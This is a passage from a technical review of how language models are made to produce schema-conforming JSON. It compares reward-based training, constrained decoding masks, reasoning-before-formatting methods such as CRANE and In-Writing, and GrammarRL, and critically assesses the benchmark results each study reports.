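The researchers trained a base model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20,000 examples, which took about 20 hours on eight high-end GPUs. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 worked examples in about three hours on one GPU. On 6,500 extraction tasks, the fine-tuned model got 62.4% of fields right on average, compared with 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Extraneous or malformed content made up 0.27% of the fine-tuned model's output and about 11% for the other two.

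These results show that a small model with specialised training can beat large general ones on a narrow task. They are weaker evidence that the reward helped, because the comparison does not include the small model after reinforcement learning but before fine-tuning. The worked examples may therefore account for much of the improvement.

### Scoring partly valid output

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, turned to rewards because they lacked good examples. They collected about 40,000 real schemas, with an average nesting depth of nearly 17. To fine-tune a model on these, they would have needed a valid object for each one, but neither automatic generators nor prompted language models produced enough valid objects for the complex schemas. A validator can score an object without a reference, so the model could learn from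 its own attempts.

Their test set, SchemaBench, has 3,746 schemas that they kept out of the training data. In one group of tasks, the model must produce an object that fits a complex schema. A second group adds rules in ordinary language to a field's description, such as requiring a phone number in a certain format or text in a certain encoding. In the third, the model must copy a string full of special characters into a field, with backslashes in the right places. A single mistake can make the whole object unreadable. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 8.4% of these copying tasks.

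Lu and colleagues argue that a pass/fail reward is too sparse under such conditions, because nearly all outputs score zero and a missing bracket is treated the same as nonsense. Their finer validator calculates a correctness ratio, the share of tokens in the output that are correct. If the text can't be parsed as JSON, the validator splits it at the error, pads the break and checks the rest. Suppose a ticket object is 40 tokens long and the only wrong token is "Negative", which should be lowercase. The pass/fail reward would be zero, but the correctness ratio would be 39/40, or 0.975.

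The finer score lets training favour the better of two failures. But it also gives almost full marks to an object that no software can use, so the last correction, the one that matters to the shop, adds very little reward.

The training program adds this score to the score from a learned reward model, which it updates during training. It then compares each output's total with the average total of the other outputs for the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. If all the outputs are fully valid, their validity scores are equal and cancel here too, so the model learns nothing more about validity from them.

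Lu and colleagues also had the model write its reasoning inside the object. They used JSON5, an extension of JSON that allows comments, and the validator ignores whatever the comments contain. A ticket might look like this:

```
{
  // Late parcel, crushed box, no answer by phone. The product is fine.
  "sentiment": "negative",
  // Three separate problems, so three entries.
  "complaints": ["late delivery", "damaged packaging", "phone line unanswered"],
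  // Must be the customer's own words.
  "quotation": "the box was crushed"
}
```

The model can write its reasoning about each field in a comment just before filling it in, so it doesn't need a separate "reason" field. The software that receives the object has to accept or remove the comments, since ordinary JSON doesn't allow them.

The table shows the share of SchemaBench tasks on which each model produced an acceptable object, in per cent.

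| Model | Complex schemas | Rules in descriptions | Special characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained on the task | 84.5 | 61.6 | 37.1 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
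| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on every task for both models. The gap was widest for rules in descriptions, where the larger model scored 32 points higher with reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning was at a disadvantage because it relies on good examples to copy, and Lu and colleagues had turned to rewards because they lacked such examples.

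A shorter experiment with the smaller model tested the parts of the method separately. A plain pass/fail reward raised the model's average from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding the finer validator brought it to 35.6%, and adding the comments instead brought it to 44.9%. The reasoning comments helped much more than partial credit did, at least early in training. A developer could ask for such comments in the prompt without any training, but the experiment doesn't show how much that alone would help.

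These tasks accept any content that meets the rules, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still solve problems when answering in JSON. On all four question sets, the larger model kept more of its ability after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. But the smaller model did worse after reinforcement learning on three of the four, including general knowledge, where it scored 58.0% against 61.5%. The scores on one set of mathematics problems look doubtful, since the untrained Llama 3.1 8B got 85.6% and GPT-4o only 41.4%.

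On a separate test of calling software tools, the larger model scored 70.1% with reinforcement learning and 52.7% with fine-tuning. The smaller model did worse with reinforcement learning, scoring 57.0% compared with 64.1% for fine-tuning, though Lu and colleagues present this result as another success for their method.

### Rewards compared with good examples

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SO-Bench*, compared rewards and fine-tuning on the same examples. Their task was to read information from an image and return it in a given schema. A model with three billion parameters received −0.1 for unreadable JSON. For anything else the reward was

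α × (share of the reference fields that the output matches)²

with α = 1 for a valid object and 0.8 for an invalid one. Validity earns nothing on its own here, and a valid object with no correct fields gets zero.

Training with this reward on 14,000 examples raised the share of valid objects from 58.7% to 72.0% and the share of correct fields from 45.6% to 47.1%. Fine-tuning on the same 14,000 examples raised them to 81.3% and 54.9%. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50,000 other examples before training it with the reward, the reward added less than a percentage point to either figure. They suspect that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from the examples, which frontier models had written.

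Together with Lu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the availability of good examples matters more than whether one kind of training is better in general. A reward is most useful when correct outputs are hard to obtain but easy to check.

How much a reward can teach also depends on what the checking program can detect. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) combines rewards for valid JSON, correct field names and plausible values, much as *RL-Struct* (2025) combines rewards for syntax and structure. None of these rewards distinguishes an informed answer from generic filler that passes the schema check. The framework therefore adds a second language model as a judge, instructed to ignore formatting and score only the content. A judge can assess qualities that a grammar can't express, but its scores are less certain than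 a validator's results.

### The missing comparison with a mask

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues ran constrained decoding on the models they trained, or tested whether using it on the untrained model would have worked as well as the training. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that constrained decoding guarantees conformity to the schema, but object that it is complex to set up and slightly delays generation. Lu and colleagues cite findings that it can lower output quality.

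A mask would probably have done as well on some of SchemaBench's tasks. In the complex-schema group, the model only has to produce a valid object. A mask should achieve this for nearly every schema that the engine fully supports, provided the output ends in time, so 90.5% after a long training run looks less impressive. For strings with special characters, a mask would keep the object readable but couldn't ensure that the model had copied the right string. The group with rules in the descriptions provides the best case for the reward. Training more than doubled both models' scores there, whereas a mask made from the schema wouldn't enforce those rules because a grammar engine doesn't read descriptions. However, a developer who knew the rules in advance could write many of them into the schema as text patterns.

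Feng and colleagues compared prompting with OpenAI's and Google's structured-output services, but they used those companies' models, not the one they had trained. On about 1,200 tasks, GPT-5 returned valid objects 99.7% of the time when the schema was only in the prompt and 95.0% of the time through the service. It also got slightly more fields right with the prompt alone, 64.5% against 62.7%. For the older GPT-4o, the service raised validity from 92.4% to 99.7% but lowered the share of correct fields from 63.0% to 60.5%. The GPT-5 results fit the view that a sufficiently well-trained model hardly needs a mask, but they can't establish it. A service that fully enforced the schema should not have returned 5% invalid objects, and the test doesn't show whether the cause was faulty enforcement, unfinished outputs or something else.

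## The case for free reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Masks and format rewards both affect a model's reasoning when the reasoning has to go inside the JSON object. Some researchers argue that neither method should apply to the reasoning. The shop's software uses only the final fields, so the model could reason in any form and follow the schema at the end.

Rewards can leave the reasoning free by checking only the tags and the answer, not the text between the thinking tags, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Most of the argument for free reasoning has been about prompts and decoding masks.

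### The study that started the dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all far weaker than today's leading models. They compared four levels of strictness. At the loosest, the model answered in ordinary prose. Next came two-pass generation, and then a prompt that described a schema with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. The strictest was JSON mode, which makes a service return JSON. They assumed that providers implement it with constrained decoding.

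The reasoning tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), joining the last letters of four names, and Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. There were also four classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Each score is an average over nine versions of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three models with published JSON-mode scores.

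| Task | Model | Prose | Schema in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
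| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally reduce it more. The table only partly supports this. Gemini did better on last letters with a schema in the prompt than when it answered in prose, and Llama did better on GSM8K in JSON mode than with the schema in the prompt. On Shuffled Objects, asking for JSON raised the scores of Gemini and Claude.

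Field order explains the collapse on the last-letter task for at least one model. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it had to write the four letters before working them out.

Other losses came from output that could not be parsed. Claude's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% in prose to 23.4% with a schema in the prompt, but about 60% of the JSON responses were unparseable. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema, Claude scored 87.0%. Parsing errors can't explain Llama's 42-point drop on last letters when the prompt asked for JSON, since its parsing error rate was only 0.15%.

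On the classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat the alternatives. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrows the possible answers, so the model makes fewer mistakes when it picks one.

They later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's service that enforces a full schema. With the schema enforced, it scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in prose. Its score was about one point lower than in prose on Shuffled Objects and three points higher on last letters. These gaps are smaller than the variation between prompts and much smaller than the steep drops in the table.

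### The reply from .txt

In November 2024, Kurt published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, the company that develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt re-ran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B and found that the mask improved every score: from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the gains are small. The four-point gain on last letters amounts to six more correct answers out of 150.

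Kurt's strongest objection concerns the prompts. In the JSON-mode test on last letters, the prompt told Llama to use "the tool" without saying what the tool was, mentioning JSON or naming any fields. The resulting score of 7.6% is therefore very little evidence about JSON. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later found more errors, which they describe in *Thinking Before Constraining*, a separate paper from their *Constrained Decoding*. Some prompts for Shuffled Objects listed seven choices but told the model to pick one of four, and some of the worked examples had nothing to do with the task.

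He is also right to object that JSON mode is not the same as enforcing a schema. The difference matters here because JSON mode let GPT-3.5 put the answer before its reasoning. A mask built from a grammar that puts the reasoning field first would have prevented this.

The objection to the answer parser is weaker. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract final answers from the models' responses, and Kurt argues that this extraction accounts for much of the prose score. He scored one set of recorded last-letter responses in three ways. The score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a few looser patterns that he wrote by hand. So prose is awkward to parse, as .txt would say, but Claude did not inflate the prose score in this set.

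Castillo (2024), in *Structured Outputs Can Hurt the Performance of LLMs*, noticed that Kurt's prompts for GSM8K and last letters included JSON instructions and examples even in the "unstructured" condition. Kurt's comparison therefore measured the effect of the mask, not the format tax. Kurt's schema for last letters also required the answer to be four capital letters, which helps for reasons unrelated to JSON.

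Castillo repeated the experiment with prompts that asked for plain text in the unstructured condition. Llama's results hardly changed, which supports Kurt. But GPT-4o mini did worse on Shuffled Objects when OpenAI's service enforced the schema, scoring 89.8% against 95.1% for prose. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 65.9% against 92.7%. On the other two tasks, the scores differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

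So the largest losses that Tam and colleagues reported are poor evidence against enforcing a schema, but Kurt's flat denial that structured generation hurts performance is based on only one model. Better prompts closed most of the gaps, but one remained.

### What a finite grammar rules out

Results like these depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit that holds for every transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. Their argument concerns how many calculations a model can do one after another.

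To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through the same number of layers however long the input is. A longer input only adds work within each layer. Earlier theoretical work showed that a threshold circuit can reproduce this calculation. A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates in which each gate takes the output of the one before as an input. For a single token, some fixed depth C is enough for inputs of any length.

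Now suppose the grammar allows only a finite number of outputs. One of them must be the longest, with N tokens, so the depth needed for a complete answer is at most

N × C

The mask doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the model's probabilities by ones and zeros. N and C are both constants, so the model gets no extra sequential steps as the problem grows.

A model might be asked whether a passenger can travel from one station to another on a network of one-way railway lines. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single token, however large the network is. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can't solve this problem for networks of every size. If they are right, and TC⁰ (the problems such circuits can solve) is different from NL (a class that includes the railway problem), no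 transformer under this grammar can always answer correctly.

A model with room to reason could list the stations it can reach, then the stations reachable from those, and so on. The number of tokens would grow with the map. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this is enough in principle. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a transformer that can write out the machine's steps and then its answer, provided the machine finishes in a reasonable number of steps. A grammar of the following form permits this and still guarantees the format of the answer:

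output → reasoning answer

According to the proof, the problem comes from the lack of space for reasoning, not from the mask itself. A model that obeyed a prompt to answer only "yes" or "no" would have the same limit without any mask.

The theorem also applies only to finite sets of outputs, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge. The original ticket schema allows infinitely many outputs because a complaint can have any length. Limiting the "reason" field to 100 characters could make the set finite if every other field were limited too. But the theorem is about what happens as problems grow without bound, so the shop can't use it to determine whether 100 characters are too few for a complaint about a blender, or to predict how many points a real model will lose on a benchmark.

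### Switching the mask on for the answer

The proof constructs a special transformer for each Turing machine, so Banerjee and colleagues needed a different method for existing models. Theirs, also called CRANE, works as follows:

1. The prompt and its worked examples tell the model to write formal expressions between the markers `<<` and `>>`.
2. The model starts to reason without a mask.
3. When the opening marker appears, the decoder begins to enforce the grammar.
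4. When the closing marker appears, the decoder removes the mask and the model can go on reasoning.

The model may open and close the markers many times, and the grammar applies each time. Its last expression is the answer.

The test used GSM-Symbolic, a version of the school mathematics problems with variables in place of numbers. For example, given that fog takes t minutes to cover d miles of a city y miles across, the model has to give a formula for the time it takes to cover the whole city. A solver then checks whether the formula is equivalent to the reference answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the nine models.

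| Model | No reasoning, no mask | No reasoning, mask | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

CRANE scored highest for all nine models, 2 to 10 points above reasoning without a mask. Its lead over ordinary constrained decoding is less informative, because there the models were prompted to write only the expression. They did about as well as unmasked models that also gave no reasoning, and sometimes better. Their low scores came from skipping the reasoning, and there is no sign that the mask did any harm.

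CRANE's advantage over unmasked reasoning comes at least partly from better syntax. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of well-formed expressions rose from 82% to 94%.

FOLIO, a set of 203 logic problems that the model translates for a theorem prover to solve, is a fairer test. The grammar for ordinary constrained decoding allowed comments, so the model could reason there even under the mask. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0% with unmasked reasoning, 39.4% with the mask on throughout and 46.3% with CRANE. The prover could read about 86% of the translations in both masked conditions, so CRANE's extra seven points must come from better content. For the two Qwen models in the test, CRANE's advantage over full masking was three and five points, which is only six and ten problems.

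CRANE's mask can still interfere with reasoning, because it also applies to expressions the model writes while reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the grammar for GSM-Symbolic allows `int()`, which cuts off decimals, but not `round()`, which some problems require.

### A reasoning field at the start of the schema

The simplest way to let the model reason before it answers is to put a text field for reasoning at the start of the schema. The shop's schema would start with a "reasoning" field, followed by the complaints, the quotation and finally the sentiment. JSON Schema can't require this order, so the developer needs a grammar engine that enforces it.

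Kurt recommends this arrangement, and it fits into a single call with an ordinary mask. But the reasoning is still a JSON string, and any length limit in the schema cuts it off. Kurt's schema capped it at 250 characters, which is enough to go through four names but would be tight for a long calculation.

The field's name also affects the result. The decoder writes the name into the output before the model fills in the value, so the model processes it like any other text. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The object had a reasoning field and an answer field. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", and enforced the name with XGrammar. The prompt also described the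 schema, and that description could use either name, regardless of which one XGrammar enforced.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, for three of the models.

| Where the long name appeared | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 81.3 | 60.5 | 79.5 |
| Enforced schema only | 89.1 | 48.5 | 76.4 |
| Prompt only | 84.2 | 63.5 | 82.2 |
| Both | 88.1 | 68.5 | 82.8 |

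Changing only the field name that the decoder enforces improved five of the seven models and harmed the other two, with effects from +7.8 to −12.1 points. The prompt then describes one name while the decoder forces another, and this mismatch may have lowered the Llama models' scores. A developer would normally change both names together, which improved six of the seven models and lowered the seventh's score by two points.

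The effect is hard to predict for any one model. The longer enforced name raised the GSM8K score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 6.4 points with greedy decoding but lowered it by 13.4 with sampling. On Math500, a harder set of problems, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that two studies can enforce the same structure and get different results because of a field name. Le did not test the models without a mask, so the experiment can't show whether a well-chosen name makes up for the harm a mask does.

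### Two-pass generation

Two-pass generation removes the schema from the reasoning stage altogether. For the shop, the first call would ask for the complaints and the tone in prose, and the second would ask for the same content as a JSON object. The second model can be different from the first, and its output can be masked or not. (A masked version, in which the second call writes the final answer from an unconstrained draft, is the subject of *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026).)

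Tam and colleagues found that two-pass generation scored almost the same as prose for most models, as expected when both start from the same answer. Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower with two passes because it sometimes introduced errors in the second pass.

The second call can also introduce errors, since nothing forces a model to copy faithfully. Nguyen and colleagues looked through Tam and colleagues' records and found that the model extracting the answers sometimes corrected them. For example, removing hyphens or spaces from a response to the last-letter task could turn a wrong answer into a right one. On the diagnosis task, the extracting model sometimes added a conversational phrase before a correct diagnosis, which made it harder to match with the answer key.

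Failed extraction also affects how to read the gains on classification. Gemma 2 9B scored 22.9% on diagnosis when a second model extracted its answers from prose, and 53.0% when the prompt asked for JSON from the start. Nguyen and colleagues reused the prose prompts, let Gemma answer freely, and then made it state its diagnosis under constrained decoding. It scored 50.1%. Much of JSON's apparent advantage on that task may therefore come from failed extraction rather than better diagnoses.

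### A trigger token that starts the mask

The method in *Thinking Before Constraining*, called In-Writing, puts both stages into one call. The developer chooses one or more trigger tokens, and generation proceeds in this order:

1. The decoder samples tokens without a mask and adds them to the text.
2. If it draws a trigger token, it leaves that token out and turns on the mask.
3. From then on, it allows only tokens that fit the schema.
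4. It stops when the object is complete.

Starting the mask at an opening curly bracket can cut off a model's reasoning. JSON objects begin with that bracket, but a model may also write one in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then forces it to answer at once. Nguyen and colleagues call this premature triggering. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% when either a curly bracket or the end-of-text token could start the mask, and 93.4% when only the end-of-text token could. With the end-of-text token as the only trigger, the model reasons until it would normally stop, and the decoder then makes it add a short JSON object. In most of the tests, this added 5 to 20 tokens to the output.

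Nguyen and colleagues report gains of up to 27% over "natural generation", but this comparison needs some care because the prose and In-Writing conditions contain the same reasoning. A prose response scored zero if it lacked the expected phrase "answer is:" or an extractable answer after it. Fewer than half of Qwen3-1.7B's GSM8K responses met that requirement, while every In-Writing output could be parsed. In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly worked out that a dancer's partner was Helga but never gave the letter of that option. The mask made it add an object with the letter A.

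In-Writing also beat ordinary constrained decoding, where the mask applied to both a reasoning field and an answer field, in most of the tests on newer models. Without worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.4% on GSM8K with In-Writing and 85.7% under the full mask. One exception was Qwen3-8B on the last letters task, where it scored 74.0% with In-Writing and 78.4% under the full mask. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the scores labelled "Constrained" are Tam and colleagues' results with the schema in the prompt, so they are not evidence about masks.

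In-Writing's largest reported lead is over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, where Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 77% with In-Writing and 45% with CRANE. But the two scores come from different marking methods. Banerjee and colleagues used a solver to check whether formulas were equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues considered many of the reference answers faulty, so they marked In-Writing's answers by hand and treated different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent. They did not re-mark CRANE's outputs this way, so an unknown part of the 32-point gap comes from more lenient marking.

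Even if the mask starts after the reasoning, the model can still produce an object that contradicts the reasoning. In one GSM8K response, the model concluded that the final answer was 0 and then wrote 30 in the answer field. In another, it concluded that the answer was $52,500 and wrote 52. Both conclusions were wrong, so these mismatches didn't lower the score, but the same thing could happen to a correct conclusion.

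### An unconstrained thinking block

Models trained to reason in a thinking block already produce a marker that closes the block, and the decoder can use it as the trigger for applying the mask. Unlike a curly bracket, this marker has no other use, so it's unlikely to appear in the middle of a calculation. For the shop's tickets, the model could reason at any length, and the visible output would contain only the three fields in the original schema.

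Commercial services offer something similar. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation describes grammar-constrained sampling for Claude models. According to the website Seven Mental's notes on that documentation, the grammar constrains the response but not the thinking.

The decoder has to handle models that don't always think first. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which uses this method to make models mark passages in a text without altering it, describes the problem. The developer's software opens the thinking block for some models, but others have to open it themselves and may answer straight away instead. A decoder that waits for the closing marker would then leave the whole answer unconstrained. For these models, the decoder allows the first token to be either the marker that opens a thinking block or the start of a valid answer.

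The guarantee also holds only if the model finishes its reasoning. If it reaches the token limit while thinking, the mask never takes effect and the answer is empty. A developer can limit the length of the thinking block and force it to close, but that again restricts the reasoning.

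## The case for training and constraining together

The methods in the last section change when the mask applies but leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train a model to give better answers under the mask. The argument for combining the two is that the mask guarantees that the output follows the schema, and training makes a good answer likely within that schema.

Training can correct the relative probabilities of the permitted labels, which a mask leaves unchanged. A mask blocks the rare invalid outputs that the model seldom produces during training and so has little chance to learn to avoid. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) uses the term "semantic gap" for wrong content in correctly structured output.

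### OpenAI's two-part approach

When OpenAI launched its structured-output service in August 2024, it used both methods. The company first trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas and write output that fits them. This version alone scored 93% on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas. OpenAI considered that too unreliable for developers and added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%. GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40% on the same test, but the two models differ in much more than their schema training.

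Validity rose similarly when Feng and colleagues used the service with GPT-4o, but the share of correct fields fell slightly. OpenAI's guarantee excludes unfinished outputs and requests that the model refuses for safety reasons. Refusals arrive in a separate field, which the shop's software would have to check before reading a ticket.

OpenAI did not say whether it trained the model with rewards or with examples. It also did not report a score for a model that used the mask without the schema training, so its figures can't show how much the training adds when the mask is used.

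### Measuring training and masking separately

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *SLOT*, but they fine-tuned on examples instead of training with rewards. They trained small models to do the second step of two-pass generation, turning another model's prose into JSON. They measured schema accuracy, which is the share of outputs with the right field names and value types. They also measured content similarity, which is how close the values are in meaning to those of a reference object, with a missing field scoring zero.

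The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama 3.2 1B with Outlines as the grammar engine. The first two columns of figures average four test sets of fairly simple descriptions. The last two come from software problem reports on GitHub, which have long, nested schemas.

| Method | Schema accuracy, simple sets | Content similarity, simple sets | Schema accuracy, GitHub | Content similarity, GitHub |
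|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 11.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Mask | 99.5 | 81.9 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 90.6 | 52.2 | 46.2 |
| Both | 99.9 | 91.9 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

The results on the simple sets fit the argument well. The mask alone makes the format nearly perfect, and adding training raises content similarity by ten points and hardly changes the format. Most of that benefit comes from the training, since fine-tuning without a mask does only slightly worse than combining the two.

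On the GitHub reports, the combination did far worse than either method alone. The likely causes are outputs that never ended or parts of the schema that Outlines did not enforce. The engine probably matters, because an untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 97.1% schema accuracy on these reports with XGrammar and 76.4% with Outlines. But Outlines alone can't explain why training made the small model's result so much worse. The combination did help the larger Mistral 7B on average, raising its schema accuracy from 98.2% to 99.5% and its content similarity from 92.9% to 94.0%.

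### Sampling rollouts under the grammar

Wang and colleagues trained their models on finished examples and applied the mask only afterwards. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask during training, so the model learns from its own attempts while the grammar constrains them.

The aim is to keep a masked greedy decoder from choosing a likely token that the grammar then forces it to complete in an unlikely way. One task is to translate English into gloss, a notation that writes a signed sentence as a row of terms in capitals. In one example, the untrained model began with the token "THE", to which it gave a probability of 0.82. In this grammar, "THE" can only be the start of a longer term, so the mask forced the model to complete it as "THEREFORE-DESC" through tokens to which it gave almost no probability. The same thing happened later in the sentence.

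Training adds a small set of adjustable weights to a model and keeps the original, frozen model as a judge. For each input, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model samples three outputs under the mask.
2. Beam search supplies a fourth, also under the mask.
3. The frozen model scores all four without the mask.
4. The training program compares the scores and makes the better outputs more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from the frozen one.

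After training, the model generates one output per input with ordinary greedy decoding under the mask.

The procedure needs no reference answers because both parts of the reward come from the frozen model's own probabilities. The direct reward measures how likely the output y is, given the input x:

direct(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log P₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

P₀ is the frozen model's probability without the mask, and |y| is the number of tokens in the output. The reverse reward measures how well the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the output:

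reverse(x, y) = (1/|x|) × Σ log P₀(xₖ | y, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

The program feeds the frozen model the real input and reads off the probability of each token, so the model doesn't have to generate any text for this.

The two rewards penalise different faults. A ticket object with the single complaint "problem" might be quite likely under the model, because vague words fit almost any ticket. But a reader couldn't tell from it that the box was crushed or that nobody answered the phone, so its reverse reward would be low.

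The total reward is the average of the two, after dividing each by its typical spread within a group:

r = ½ × direct(x, y) ÷ s₁ + ½ × reverse(x, y) ÷ s₂

Tuccio and colleagues measure the spreads s₁ and s₂ before training, on 100 unlabelled inputs. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other outputs in the group, the comparison that Lu and colleagues also used. With N + 1 outputs, that is

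Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/N) × Σ rⱼ over all j ≠ i

If four outputs received rewards of −1.0, −1.4, −1.6 and −2.0, their advantages would be +0.67, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.67. Tuccio and colleagues preferred this leave-one-out method to GRPO because their groups are small and mix sampled outputs with one from beam search.

### Why the scores ignore the mask

The mask determines which outputs enter the group, but the rewards and the training update use the model's probabilities without the mask. Suppose the grammar allows only one token after "THE", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.001. Rescaling after the mask raises that probability to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so a masked score would not penalize the unlikely token. The unmasked score falls by about 6.9, because the natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −6.9.

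When the mask leaves only one legal token, that token's masked probability is 1 whatever the weights are, so the model being trained would learn nothing from that step if the update used masked probabilities. An update based on unmasked probabilities can make a bad path less likely. However, the program then samples from the masked distribution and updates the unmasked one, so the update isn't the exact gradient of the expected reward under the mask.

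### Reward that goes wholly to content

Under the mask, every finished rollout is valid, so a format reward would be the same for all of them and cancel out. GrammarRL therefore uses no format reward, and every difference in reward comes from content. For the shop, no difference in reward would come from a greeting before the object, and the model could learn from the first step which sentiment and which complaints suit a ticket.

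The drawback is that nothing directly rewards the model for writing valid output on its own. Tuccio and colleagues tested the trained models only under the mask, so their results don't show whether the models could follow the schema without it.

Dropping the format reward may also remove a useful side effect. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn descriptions of business procedures into diagrams written as compact JSON. They tested 48 configurations, varying the reward, the starting model and whether a grammar constrained decoding. A penalty for invalid output had no measurable effect on Llama 3.1 8B, but it made Qwen 2.5 14B less likely to settle on one template for every description. If a mask prevents most invalid outputs, such a penalty applies less often, and the developer may need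 another way to keep the outputs varied.

### Results on three tasks

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The models had to produce gloss, which has a vocabulary of 16,120 terms, assign the abstracts of scientific papers to a field and subfield, and fill a JSON object with the names of people, organisations, places and other entities in a sentence. The table reports BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, for gloss and F1 for the other tasks. All scores run from 0 to 100, and every method in the table uses the mask.

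| Task | Model | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| Gloss | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 64.8 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Gloss | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 43.7 | 52.6 | 49.2 |
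| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| Names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 59.7 | 78.7 |

With both rewards, the trained model beat the untrained one under greedy decoding in all nine settings, by 9.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.0 point on abstracts to 22.8 on gloss, both with the smallest model. The grammar constrained the output both before and after training, so none of this improvement comes from fixing the format.

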